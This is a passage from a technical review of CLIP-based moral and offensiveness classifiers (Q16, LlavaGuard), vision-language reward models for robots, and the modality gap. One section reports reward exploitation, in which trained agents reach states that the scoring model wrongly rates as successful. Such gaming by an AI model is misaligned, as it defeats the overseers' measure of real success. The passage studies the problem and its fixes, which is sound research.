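| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

The score depends on more than the verb, since "killing time" is rated harmless. But "eating meat" scores almost as badly as "eating humans", and "helping old people" is barely positive. A list with many obvious cases can produce a high correlation despite errors like these.

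Schramowski and colleagues also tested the direction on 966 pairs of similar ETHICS sentences, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. The acceptable sentence had the higher score in 84.16% of the pairs, although the method used no ETHICS training data. This task is easier than the one Jeong and colleagues set their classifier, because comparing two sentences requires no threshold.

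The direction can also steer another model. The researchers had GPT-2, an older text generator, discard any candidate next word that would make the text's score negative. For prompts that already tended towards toxic language, the chance that at least one of ten completions was toxic fell from 71% to 31%.

### From a direction to two labels

An earlier version of this work used no principal component analysis. It compared the embedding $u$ of a question with the embeddings of two answers, $a$ for "Yes, you should" and $b$ for "No, you should not", and took the difference between the cosine similarities. If all three vectors have length 1, then

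$$\cos(a,u) - \cos(b,u) = u \cdot (a - b)$$

Two written labels therefore define a direction too, from $b$ to $a$. In a joint embedding space, $u$ can also be the embedding of a photograph.

Schramowski and Kersting (2021) tried this with CLIP in *Inferring Offensiveness in Images from Natural Language Supervision*. Schramowski and colleagues (2022) named the method Q16, after question 16 in a widely used checklist for documenting datasets. The question asks whether any of the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety.

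In its simplest form, the method uses two prompts, "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative". CLIP's text encoder embeds the prompts, and its image encoder embeds the image. The image gets the label of the prompt with the higher cosine similarity to it, even if both similarities are low. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.23 to the negative prompt and 0.20 to the positive one is labeled negative.

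The researchers also tried "moral" and "immoral", "praiseworthy" and "blameworthy", and "good behavior" and "bad behavior". "Positive" and "negative" worked best, which is a slight problem for a test of moral knowledge because a picture of a flooded village is negative even though everyone in it may have done nothing wrong. The people who rated SMID answered a narrower question, which was whether the image portrayed something immoral or blameworthy, or something moral or praiseworthy.

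### Results on SMID, before and after prompt tuning

Schramowski and Kersting tested only on SMID photographs that were clearly bad (mean rating below 2.5) or clearly good (above 3.5), which left out 43% of the database. Calling every image they kept immoral would be right 57% of the time.

The two written prompts did about as well as linear probes on networks pre-trained on ImageNet. A linear probe is a single trained layer on top of a frozen network. These probes were trained on about 1,500 labelled SMID images and reached 78% or 82% accuracy, depending on the size of the ImageNet collection. The written prompts used no labelled images, except in the researchers' choice of the best pair of words. The prompts recognized negative images well and positive ones less well, which suggests that the boundary between the two labels was in the wrong place.

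To improve on this, the researchers used prompt tuning. They ran the two prompts through the text encoder once and then adjusted the resulting vectors directly, leaving both encoders unchanged. With $z_+$ and $z_-$ for the two vectors, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\log\frac{e^{\cos(x,\,z_y)}}{e^{\cos(x,\,z_+)}+e^{\cos(x,\,z_-)}}$$

where $X$ is a batch of image embeddings and $z_y$ is the vector that matches the human label of image $x$. This is like CLIP's own loss with only two captions to choose from.

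Sixty labelled images were enough to raise the accuracy of the ViT versions of CLIP above 90%. With the full training set of 1,506 images, the results were:

| Network | Pre-training data | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | linear probe | 78.4% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | all weights retrained | 80.8% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | linear probe | 82.1% |
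| ResNet50 | ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | all weights retrained | 85.0% |
| ResNet50 | CLIP's image-text pairs | prompt tuning | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP's image-text pairs | prompt tuning | 94.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP's image-text pairs | prompt tuning | 96.3% |

The ResNet50 rows are the most informative comparison because the networks have the same design. Pre-training on captioned pictures gave better results than pre-training on pictures labeled by object, even when the researchers retrained every weight of the ImageNet networks. They also ran a principal component analysis on CLIP's embeddings of the SMID images, without using the ratings. The second component roughly separated moral pictures from immoral ones, so CLIP encodes something close to this distinction before any tuning.

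However, the 96.3% figure does not measure transfer from text, because the tuned vectors are no longer the embeddings of any sentence and their positions come from labelled photographs. By the equation above, a pair of them amounts to a linear classifier trained on image embeddings. Only the zero-shot result, around 80%, measures how well the written words work without this tuning. Starting from words may explain why 60 images were enough, but neither paper reports a comparison with tuning from random vectors.

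All these figures are for clear cases. The classifier never trained on photographs that people rated as morally neutral, which make up most of an ordinary image collection.

### Gas masks and guillotines

Schramowski and colleagues used the tuned classifier to audit two such collections. They retuned it, lowering the cut-off for immoral examples from 2.5 to 1.5 so that only the worst images would count as immoral.

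In ImageNet, it flagged 40,501 of 1,331,167 images, or 3%. The class with the most flagged images was gas masks (797), followed by guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). It also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. ImageNet averages about 1,330 images per class, so roughly 60% of the gas mask images were flagged as "inappropriate".

A gas mask on a shelf harms nobody, and its purpose is to protect the wearer. The likely explanation is that gas masks appear in pictures and captions about war and disaster, which puts them close to scenes of harm in CLIP's space. The classifier scores that closeness, and it has no separate way to check whether anyone in the picture is doing something wrong. The researchers themselves note that such objects may be perfectly appropriate for training an object classifier. They got more from classes with only a few flagged images, where something unusual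 had set a picture apart:

- a bathtub stained with blood
- a person murdered with a screwdriver
- swastikas in the classes "mailbag" and "military uniform"
- people in Ku Klux Klan robes in the class "drum"

Some of the flagged images were misogynistic pictures that an earlier search by hand had missed.

In OpenImages, the classifier flagged 43,395 of 1,743,042 images, or 2.5%. One of them shows American soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Human annotators had already drawn boxes on it and labelled it "person", "man", "clothing" and "human face". Other flagged images seemed to show zombies. Some of these showed only costumes and make-up, but many showed real wounds.

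The audits show that the classifier can find terrible images in collections too large to check by hand. They do not give the share of flagged images that people would confirm, or the number of bad images the classifier missed, so they do not show how reliable it is. Schramowski and colleagues advise against deleting images automatically. Their full system writes captions for the flagged images and summarizes them in word clouds, and a person then decides what to record.

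### Independent tests and later filters

Q16 became a standard tool anyway. LAION, the organization behind some of the largest public image-text collections, used it to report unsafe images in its data. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) later tested it in *UnsafeBench* on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images they labelled themselves. Its F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, ranged from 0.475 for harassment to 0.784 for shocking images, with 0.648 for violence. These scores are much lower than the 0.97 the ViT-B/16 version reached on SMID. The new test covered different kinds of harm and did not exclude borderline pictures by rating. Its labels were also less certain, since the annotators agreed only moderately.

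GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images and text, did better than Q16 in most categories, with an overall score of 0.709. But Q16 did better on hateful images, and GPT-4V took 50 minutes and cost about $20 to classify 1,000 pictures. Q16 did worse on pictures in the style of an oil painting, missing more of the violence it had detected in the original photographs as the researchers made the style stronger.

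Qu and colleagues did not score Q16 on sexual images because it does not cover them. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) traces this gap to SMID, which contains almost no explicit nudity. Researchers therefore usually run a nudity detector alongside Q16.

Stable Diffusion's safety filter is closer to the original idea. It compares each generated picture with 20 concepts, including "nude" and "porn", in CLIP's embedding space. Qu and colleagues measured its F1 score at 0.833 on real sexual images and 0.727 on AI-generated ones, which it was built to screen. *Safe Latent Diffusion* rejected the filter as a measuring tool because it raised too many false alarms.

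Q16 remains in use. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an image generator with rewards from two other detectors and used Q16 as an outside check. The method still outperformed competing methods on Q16, so it had not merely learned to exploit the detectors that rewarded it.

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), by some of the researchers behind Q16, uses a full written policy instead of two short labels. It trains models that take an image and rules for nine categories, such as weapons, self-harm and animal cruelty, and return a rating, a category and a reason. Users can edit the rules, for example to allow pictures of cannabis in a country where it is legal.

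Before the special training, changing the written policy had little effect on the model's ratings. Helff and colleagues therefore took pictures that people had labelled unsafe, changed the policy to permit the relevant category, and trained the model to rate the same pictures as safe. Some of the labelled pictures came from SMID, so this system also depends on human judgments of images.

### Rewarding a robot for matching a written goal

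A written label can also describe a goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward, and someone normally has to program that reward by hand. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP instead. For a goal such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", the reward in each state is

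$$R(s) = \cos(g, s)$$

where $g$ is the embedding of the written goal and $s$ is the embedding of a camera image of the robot.

This reward also changes with things that have nothing to do with the goal, such as the background. To reduce their effect, the researchers added a baseline description, "a humanoid robot", with the embedding $b$. They drew a line $L$ through $b$ and $g$ and moved the image's embedding some of the way towards it:

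$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\right\|^2$$

All three vectors have length 1, and $\mathrm{proj}_L(s)$ is the point on the line closest to $s$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. At $\alpha = 0$, the formula reduces to the plain cosine similarity. At $\alpha = 1$, only the image's position along the line matters. If that position is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal, it equals

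$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\cos(g,s) - \cos(b,s)}{2\,(1 - \cos(g,b))}$$

The numerator is the same difference between two similarities that Q16 uses.

Suppose the goal and baseline descriptions have a similarity of 0.8 with each other. A clear view of the robot standing has a similarity of 0.25 with the goal and 0.27 with the baseline. A poor view of it kneeling has similarities of 0.22 and 0.20. The plain reward is higher for standing (0.25 against 0.22), even though the goal is kneeling. The corrected position ranks the two correctly, with 0.45 for standing and 0.55 for kneeling, because the quality of the view affects both similarities and cancels out.

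Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses with a simulated humanoid, using the plain reward and the first prompt they wrote for each. One of them watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
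| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

This robot may be physically unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. The researchers think the other two poses look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to recognize the difference. The baseline correction did not fix any of the three failures, and strong settings made the results worse. The correction helped more with smaller versions of CLIP and with a simpler task in which a car has to climb a hill.

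The successes depended on conditions that have little to do with the goal. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100%. The size of the model mattered even more. When Rocamonde and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP on kneeling, all but the largest had a success rate of zero, although the rewards from larger versions matched human labels steadily better.

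These goals are poses that anyone can check from a single picture, but "a robot treating someone fairly" has no fixed appearance. Rocamonde and colleagues expect the risk of a wrong reward to grow as tasks become harder to describe in one sentence. They recommend independent monitoring of agents trained this way.

### When the agent exploits the score

A reward has to be more robust than a classifier. The pictures in a Q16 audit weren't chosen to fool it, but an agent in training keeps looking for high-scoring states, including those that score high by mistake. *MARVL* (2026) describes CLIP rewards as prone to such false positives and finds the baseline correction too inflexible for complex tasks.

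Similarity scores still have the advantage of speed. *Reward-Zero* (2026) uses them to measure a robot's progress and reports about 5 milliseconds per camera frame, compared with 2 seconds for a model that first writes a caption. CLIP also ordered earlier and later frames more accurately than the caption method, though in a test of only 18 transitions. The signal was noisier when objects were small or partly hidden.

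Many newer systems ask a multimodal language model, which can process a whole video, whether the robot succeeded, but this does not remove the problem. *VLAW* (2026) found that one such model answered "yes" too often, even after extra training. Accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8 removed many of the false positives.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using rewards from the model Qwen3-VL without such a correction. The rewards rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. It had learned to reach states that the model wrongly scored as successful. A moral label used as a reward could be exploited in the same way.

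To fix this, they rewrite the instruction before training begins. A second model proposes new wordings, and the system tests each one on a few recorded demonstrations in which a person has marked the moment of success. The test gives avoiding false positives 100 times as much weight as recognizing successes. In a task that involved moving a can, the share of failures that the model rewarded fell from 26.1% to zero on the demonstrations, but the share of successes it recognized also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Robots trained with the new instructions still did better, with success rates rising by up to 40%.

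Some of the best instructions were false. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because that matched how the model processed the scene. As with Q16's tuned vectors, the wording that scores best on labelled examples may not express what the user meant.

Another option is to train a reward model on the choices of a separate model, which compares many pairs of states and picks the better one in each. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison in which this worked better than embedding similarity, rewards written as code, or asking a language model directly for a score. The resulting rewards were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

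## The modality gap and when a text-trained classifier still works

CLIP's text and image embeddings lie in separate regions of the joint space, a separation called the modality gap. A text-trained classifier often does much better than chance on images, even though their embeddings fall outside the region it was trained on. The shape of the gap helps explain this, and it can also leave the ranking of images intact while putting the threshold in the wrong place.

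### The size of the gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, all scaled to length 1. For 5,000 image-caption pairs from MS-COCO, $\Delta$ has a length of 0.82 in CLIP, where the largest possible length is 2.

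Individual image-caption pairs are even further apart. *I can't believe there's no images!* (Gu, Clark and Kembhavi, 2022) found that an MS-COCO image and its own caption have an average cosine similarity of 0.26, while two unrelated captions average 0.35. A caption about soup is therefore usually closer to a caption about a bus than to a photo of the soup. CLIP can still match pictures with captions because, for each picture, it ranks captions only against other captions.

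The mean offset accounts for only part of this distance. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) found that the average distance between an image and its caption in CLIP ViT-B/32 is 1.18, or 1.39 when squared. The mean offset has a length of 0.82, which contributes 0.67 to the squared distance. So about half of the squared distance is the same for all pairs, and the rest varies. Offsets vary less when they are averaged over all the pairs that contain a given object, such as a dog. These per-object offsets have an average length of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and point in nearly the same direction.

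The distance between means can also miss a separation. A second measure is linear separability, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% means that a linear classifier cannot distinguish the two sets, and 100% means that it separates them completely, even if their means are close.

### Where the gap comes from

The gap exists before training starts. Liang and colleagues found that the outputs of a single encoder point in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone. In trained CLIP encoders, two images have an average cosine similarity of 0.47 and two captions 0.51, whereas vectors spread evenly over all directions would average about 0. In a ResNet with random weights, the average for two images is 0.99. The cone also appears when the inputs are random noise, so the content of the data cannot be the cause. Non-linear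 functions between a network's layers make its outputs more alike with every layer. Each random set of starting weights produces a different cone, so CLIP's two encoders, which start with different weights, start with different cones.

Training does not necessarily bring the cones together. As the batch of three photographs showed earlier, subtracting the same number from every similarity leaves CLIP's loss unchanged, and so does adding an offset at right angles to everything that varies among images and captions. In *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024) proved that training moves an image embedding only along differences between text embeddings, and a text embedding only along differences between image embeddings. The loss therefore cannot move an image in a direction along which captions do not differ. In an untrained CLIP model with 512 dimensions, they found that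 25 dimensions hold 99% of the variation among images and 230 hold 99% of the variation among captions. That leaves at least 257 dimensions in which neither kind of embedding varies much, and an offset there can survive training.

Other experiments suggest that the loss can also create a gap, not just preserve an existing one. Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models from scratch on MS-COCO. In the first, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75.

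Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed every other suspected cause. They used two image encoders and no text, aligned the encoders' cones at the start, and made each matching pair from two copies of the same image. After they trained on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero, linear separability had risen from 50% to 100%. They concluded that the contrastive loss causes the gap and proposed calling it the "contrastive gap". But the distance between the means rose only from 0.00 to 0.06, so their experiment explains the separability of the two sets better than the large distance in CLIP.

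Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, attribute the distance to the temperature. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them to match two altered views of the same handwritten digit. Their mean embeddings ended up 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but only 0.07 apart at a temperature of 0.09. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01, so it finishes training in the range where the gap is large.

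Their explanation starts with the pairs a model gets wrong. At a low temperature, the loss for such a pair is roughly the best wrong caption's lead in similarity over the correct one, divided by the temperature. A lead of 0.1 at a temperature of 0.01 gives a loss of about 10. If the model cannot learn to rank the captions correctly, it can still reduce the lead to 0.02, which lowers the loss to about 2. It can do this by packing all the captions into a tight cluster some distance from the image, so that they are about equally similar to it.

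This fits a simulation by Liang and colleagues in which closing the gap raised the loss at low temperatures only when some pairs were mismatched. It could also explain the small distance in the experiment by Fahim and colleagues, whose model eventually matched every pair correctly, leaving no errors whose loss a gap could reduce. The initial cones, the missing gradient and the low temperature are compatible explanations, and ordinary CLIP training involves all three.

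In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied what the gap consists of by training sparse autoencoders on six image-text models. These networks rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Most features were active for both images and text, but some were active for only one, such as a feature for badly cropped pictures. A few very strong single-modality features behaved like constants added to every image embedding or every text embedding, and accounted for much of the gap.

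### Why a constant offset can be harmless

Zhang and colleagues worked out when a classifier gives an image and its caption the same score. A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives an embedding $u$ the score $w \cdot u$. If an image $x$ and its caption $y$ differ by the gap $g$, their scores differ by

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot y = w \cdot g$$

The difference is zero when the weights are at right angles to the gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that training on images produces such weights under these assumptions:

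- The gap is the same for every pair, so $x - y = g$.
- All image embeddings have the same component along $g$, and so differ only in directions at right angles to it.
- Apart from that component, the image embeddings average to zero.
- The classifier is linear and has no intercept (a constant added to every score). The target values average to zero.
- Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$, with $\lambda$ greater than zero.

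The proof splits each image embedding into a part $p$ at right angles to the gap and a part $\tau g$ that is the same for all images. (This $\tau$ is not the temperature.) With $t$ for the target value, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w \cdot x - t)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(w \cdot p - t)^2\right] + \tau^2 (w \cdot g)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because $p$ and $t$ both average to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on the weight along $g$. Weight along $g$ can only increase the second term, and it also increases the penalty. The best solution therefore has $w \cdot g = 0$, which gives the image and its caption the same score. The argument also applies to training on text, since captions meet the same conditions if images do.

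How the intercept is handled affects whether a text-trained classifier works on images. Suppose the targets are 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong" and half the examples are wrong, so the targets average 0.5. A classifier without an intercept still has to produce 0.5 on average. The only constant it can use is the component along the gap, so training puts weight there and the scores shift when the modality changes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average from the targets. An ordinary intercept also works if it is not penalized, because it can then supply the average while the penalty removes the weight along the gap. Without any penalty, the intercept and the component along the gap can each supply any share of the average. All these solutions fit the training text equally well but give different scores to images.

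The assumptions hold only approximately in CLIP. The cosine between the gap and an image's deviation from the average image is 0.00 on average, as the second assumption requires, but its standard deviation is 0.06. The gap also varies between pairs. The proof does not cover the network Jeong and colleagues trained on ETHICS, because that network is non-linear and minimizes cross-entropy.

Zhang and colleagues give a second argument that requires no assumption about the gap. They assume embeddings with unlimited dimensions, trained to the optimum of a loss similar to CLIP's. If every text has the same label as its paired images, a linear classifier built from the average image embedding of each class also labels the texts correctly. This condition on labels is reasonable for objects, since a caption for a picture of a dog usually mentions the dog, but it is less safe to assume for moral labels.

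### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

A simplified example uses a three-dimensional space and vectors that do not have length 1. The first coordinate measures how wrong an action is, and the third depends only on the modality. A neutral sentence lies at (0, 0, −0.5) and a neutral image at (0, 0, 0.5), so the gap is (0, 0, 1). A classifier trained on text has weights (2, 0, 1) and an intercept of 0.5, and labels anything with a score above 0 immoral.

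The neutral sentence scores −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and the neutral image scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Other inputs shift by the same amount:

| Content | First number | Score as text | Score as image | Score as image, after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind act | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless prank | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Neutral scene | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Assault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The classifier still ranks the images correctly, so the AUC is as high for images as for text. But the threshold is now too low for images, so the classifier flags the prank and the neutral scene.

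A second classifier, with weights (2, 0, −1) and an intercept of −0.5, gives every sentence exactly the same score as the first, so no test on text could distinguish them. However, it scores the neutral image at −1 and an image of a moderately bad act, whose first number is 0.4, at −0.2. It therefore misses some immoral images, whereas the first classifier flags harmless ones.

Centring repairs both. It subtracts the mean text embedding from every text embedding and the mean image embedding from every image embedding. In this example, the neutral sentence and the neutral image both move to (0, 0, 0). The classifier must then be refitted on the centred text, which changes its intercept to 0. With the old intercept of 0.5, the two neutral inputs would get equal scores, but both would be above the threshold.

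A shifted threshold could explain why Jeong and colleagues' results on NSFW images differed so much between versions of CLIP, though nobody appears to have tested this. If the AUC were similar for all three versions, the threshold would probably be the cause. If the AUC varied as much as the F-measure, the directions that separate moral from immoral content would probably differ between the versions, and centring could not fix that.

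Centring is also risky when the two sets differ in content. If three quarters of the images showed assaults and the rest kind acts, the mean image would be at (0.5, 0, 0.5). Subtracting it would move a neutral image to (−0.5, 0, 0), with a score of −1. Centring on the all-immoral image set that Jeong and colleagues collected would subtract much of what the classifier is supposed to detect. The mean of a broad collection of photographs would be safer. The text mean raises a similar problem. ETHICS consists of first-person accounts, not captions, so the difference between its mean and that of a photo collection reflects writing style and subject matter as well as modality.

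### Tests with objects and birds

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer on a task with clearer labels, detecting which of 80 kinds of object appear in an MS-COCO image or caption. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on frozen CLIP embeddings of one modality and tested them on both. The table gives the macro F1, which is the F1 score for each kind of object, averaged so that rare objects count as much as common ones:

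| Training data | Classifier | Same modality | Other modality | Other modality, with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | linear | 0.679 | 0.543 | 0.617 |
| Images | small network | 0.716 | 0.614 | 0.636 |
| Text | linear | 0.663 | 0.483 | 0.477 |
| Text | small network | 0.683 | 0.593 | 0.617 |

A linear classifier with random weights scored 0.044, so much of what the classifiers learned carried over. The losses are still substantial. The linear classifier trained on images lost 0.136 when tested on text, and centring recovered a little over half of that.

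The last two rows are closer to the moral case. Centring slightly lowered the text-trained linear classifier's macro F1 on images but raised its micro F1 from 0.532 to 0.578. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so it depends mostly on common objects. This single correction apparently helped with common objects but not with rare ones. The small network transferred better than the linear classifier even without centring, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

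The paper also reports that the linear classifier trained on images gave the same answer for an image and its caption 96.4% of the time. The classifier with random weights agreed 86% of the time, and one that always answered "absent" would be useless despite agreeing 100% of the time. With 80 decisions per pair, 96.4% agreement still means about three mismatched answers per pair. Centring reduced this to between one and two.

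A second experiment used ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. For text, Zhang and colleagues inserted the class names into 80 templates such as "a photo of a {class}". A linear classifier trained on these phrases was 99.7% accurate on other phrases of the same kind but only 49.5% accurate on photographs. Centring raised its accuracy on photographs to 50.5%. The researchers blame the lack of variety in the phrases. A classifier only has to recognize the class name in each phrase, which does little to teach it to separate similar-looking things, so its accuracy on text is a poor guide to its accuracy on images. A classifier trained on photographs was 70.9% accurate on photographs and 85.2% accurate on the phrases, because a phrase that names an object is easier to classify than a photograph of it.

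Text can also be better training data than images. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds in the training photographs are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Zhang and colleagues compared a classifier trained on these photographs with one trained only on sentences that combined every species with every background:

| Test photographs | Trained on photographs | Trained on text only |
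|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.3% | 56.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 65.2% | 77.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.5% | 90.2% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.8% | 94.4% |

The text-trained classifier did much better on the unusual combinations and a little worse on the usual ones. It is much easier to write "a photo of a duck in the forest" than to find enough such photographs. The same advantage might apply to moral scenes, provided that the sentences describe what a camera would record. But 56.4% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way choice.

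### Training with noise

Another remedy, which Gu and colleagues use in their CLOSE method, is to add noise to the text embeddings during training. A language model learns a task from text embeddings alone, such as reproducing a caption from its embedding, and receives image embeddings instead at test time. CLOSE adds a random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08 to each entry of the text embedding, then rescales the result to length 1.

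An embedding from ViT-L/14 has 768 entries, so the added noise vector has a length of about 2.2, more than twice that of the embedding. After rescaling, the noisy embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.41 with the original. The model has to recover the content from a vector that is almost as far from the original caption as an image would be.

For a linear classifier, there is a direct connection to the proof above. Adding noise $n$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to each entry of a text embedding $y$ changes the average squared error to

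$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w \cdot (y + n) - t)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(w \cdot y - t)^2\right] + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

The last term is the penalty from the proof, with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. Noise therefore discourages any weight the task does not need, including weight along the gap. The rescaling in CLOSE and the non-linear language model complicate the real case, but the effect should be similar.

Gu and colleagues compared CLOSE with a version trained on images, which serves as an upper bound:

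| Task | Text only, no noise | Text only, with noise | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, one caption per image | 16.4 | 80.5 | 113.2 |
| Captioning, several captions per image | 68.7 | 95.3 | 113.2 |
| Captioning news photographs | 32.1 | 80.8 | 105.7 |
| Visual entailment | 68.2 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| Questions about images (VQA 2.0) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions answerable from a caption | 59.8 | 62.9 | 67.9 |

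The captioning scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

Visual entailment is the closest of these tasks to moral classification. The task is to decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The model was trained on pairs of sentences, and at test time an image replaced the first sentence of each pair. Even without noise, it scored within 10 points of the model trained on images, and adding noise removed most of the remaining difference. Captioning performed very poorly without noise. A system that chooses among a few labels seems to need less precise input than one that writes a whole sentence, which is encouraging for moral classifiers. However, the first sentences in the training pairs were captions of photographs, so their content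 is much closer to that of images than the content of ETHICS scenarios is.

Gu and colleagues also tested how much the constant part of the gap matters when the model is trained with noise. They shifted the text embeddings used for training by the average difference between text and image embeddings, which raised the similarity of matched pairs from 0.26 to 0.62. Captioning scores fell slightly, from 94.4 to 92.8, and visual entailment scores from 75.9 to 75.4. Shifting the text the same distance away from the images lowered captioning to 84.3 and entailment to 71.8. A model trained with noise therefore tolerates a constant offset fairly well in some directions but not in others.

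### Connect, collapse, corrupt

Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy combine centring and noise in one method, based on a simple description of the space:

$$x - y = c + \epsilon$$

Here $c$ is the constant gap, at right angles to the content, and $\epsilon$ is random noise that differs from pair to pair. They attribute the noise to how contrastive training ends. Once an image is closer to its own caption than to any other by a sufficient margin, the loss is close to zero and the embeddings stop moving. At a low temperature, a small margin is enough, so an image's embedding can end up anywhere in a fairly large area around its caption's.

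The name of the method lists its steps. "Connect" means using a contrastive model such as CLIP to put both modalities in one space. "Collapse" is centring, which removes $c$. "Corrupt" adds noise to the training embeddings to imitate $\epsilon$. The researchers trained a captioning model on MS-COCO captions alone and tested it on images:

| Steps | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Connect only | 13.0 |
| Connect and collapse | 25.2 |
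| Connect and corrupt | 87.6 |
| Connect, collapse and corrupt | 93.3 |

Without noise, centring nearly doubled the score, but the result was still poor. Noise alone produced most of the improvement, and centring then added 5.7 points. Variation between pairs was evidently a bigger obstacle to captioning than the constant offset, which is consistent with the shift experiment by Gu and colleagues. This need not be true of a classifier with a fixed threshold, which a constant offset harms directly.

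### Why a smaller gap is not always better

The size of the gap can be measured without labels, but the evidence is against using it to predict how well a judgment transfers. Gu and colleagues used pairs from a large web collection to train a linear map that moves each caption's embedding towards that of its image. The similarity of matched MS-COCO pairs rose from 0.26 to 0.75, but the captioning score fell from 94.3 to 81.8. Liang and colleagues adjusted the gap in CLIP for several classification tasks. Some tasks improved with a larger gap and others with a smaller one, and most of the changes in performance were under one percentage point.

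Dhimoïla and colleagues found that removing the difference between the means also hurt retrieval, the task of finding the right image for a caption or the reverse. The two sets of embeddings stayed clearly apart because they differ in more than their means. Removing the single-modality features instead merged the two sets, and in five of the six models it changed retrieval by about 0.02 or less on their measure of lost recall. The exception, at 0.125, was CLIP's ViT-B/32, the version most of the moral classifiers use. These results apply to the autoencoder's reconstructions of the embeddings, which omit some of the original information.

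If the gap were exactly at right angles to the content, shifting the means would change all the candidates' similarities equally and could not affect retrieval. The harm to retrieval therefore suggests that the gap direction contains some content. The small deviations from a right angle that Zhang and colleagues measured could be enough to cause this harm. By a rough calculation from the published figures, they would change the similarity between a caption and an image by around 0.02. At CLIP's final temperature, a lead of 0.02 makes one candidate about seven times as probable as another.

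A linear classifier is safer in this respect. If its weights stay fixed, centring the image embeddings adds the same constant to every image's score, which can change which images pass the threshold but not how they rank. Rescaling the centred embeddings to length 1 can, however, change the ranking.

Mager and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the size of the gap. They fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO with several training methods and measured the gap, retrieval performance and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Their own method takes some of the wrong answers in each comparison from the same modality, so moving all the captions away from all the images no longer lowers the loss. Another method, from Fahim and colleagues, adds terms to CLIP's loss that pull matching pairs together and spread the embeddings out evenly.

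| Training method | Gap | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Mixed wrong answers, 1% | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| Added terms from Fahim and colleagues | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| Mixed wrong answers, 50% | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |
| Standard loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |

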